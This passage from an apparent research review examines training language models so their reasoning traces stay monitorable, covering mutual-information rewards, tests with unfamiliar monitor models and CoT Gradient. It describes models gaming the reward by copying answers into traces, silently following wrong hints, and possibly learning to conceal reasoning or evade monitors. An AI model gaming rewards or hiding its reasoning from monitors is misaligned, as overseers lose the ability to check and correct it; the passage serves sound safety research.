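The researchers who want traces left unscored would object that a model trained on a measure of monitorability may learn to satisfy the measure without becoming easier to monitor. Anwar and colleagues' results give this some support. When they rewarded the programming model only for the task and the monitor's approval, mutual information and the monitor's accuracy fell together, with a correlation of 0.84. Once they rewarded mutual information, the correlation dropped to 0.19. They take this as a sign that traces stayed informative under pressure, and accuracy may have had less room to vary. But with a correlation that weak, a trainer can't use rising mutual information as evidence that a monitor is doing better.

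Copying the output into the trace is an obvious way to cheat the mutual-information reward. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA with this reward, sometimes telling the model what the grader was looking for. The share of traces that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1% with one such prompt and to 26.0% with a more explicit one. The estimated mutual information rose only from 0.051 to 0.064 and 0.058, respectively, because copying an answer adds little mutual information when the other traces lead to the same answer. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, deleting copied answers from the traces hardly changed the monitorability scores.

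The mutual-information reward may also lower accuracy. In the GPQA experiment, without any hint about the grader, the model reached 81.6% accuracy with this reward, compared with 91.4% with a correctness reward.

Tests with unfamiliar monitors are more reassuring. Anwar and colleagues mainly used one monitor for both training and testing, but Fu and colleagues tested with three monitors that had played no part in training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* used judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rate traces from a model that had first learned to reason briefly. Ratings from all three judges improved by 0.18 to 0.19 points on a four-point scale.

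The gains shrink on unfamiliar tasks. That model's extra training used GPQA questions. On a separate set of GPQA questions, it recovered 56% of the monitorability lost to brevity, compared with 42% on MMLU-Pro and 24% on AIME problems. Fu and colleagues used new questions from different sources, but they made the same kinds of additions to the prompts as in training.

Jia and colleagues made a larger change with CoT Gradient. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints, then gave it wrong hints. The model followed the hints about as often after CoT Gradient as after ordinary training, and was equally accurate without them. It became less likely to acknowledge the hints it followed as ordinary training went on, but its rate of explicit acknowledgement held steady with CoT Gradient.

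A model could also learn to write open traces by default while getting better at concealing its reasoning when it has a reason to. *Monitorability Is Trainable* checked for this by asking models to obey rules about what their traces could contain. After adjusting for length, the model that reasons briefly complied 6.1% of the time before the extra training and 6.0% or 7.0% after it, depending on the setting. Compliance changed little, but this test measures obedience to simple instructions. Fu and colleagues didn't test models told to conceal their reasoning or evade a monitor, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open whether its gains would survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.
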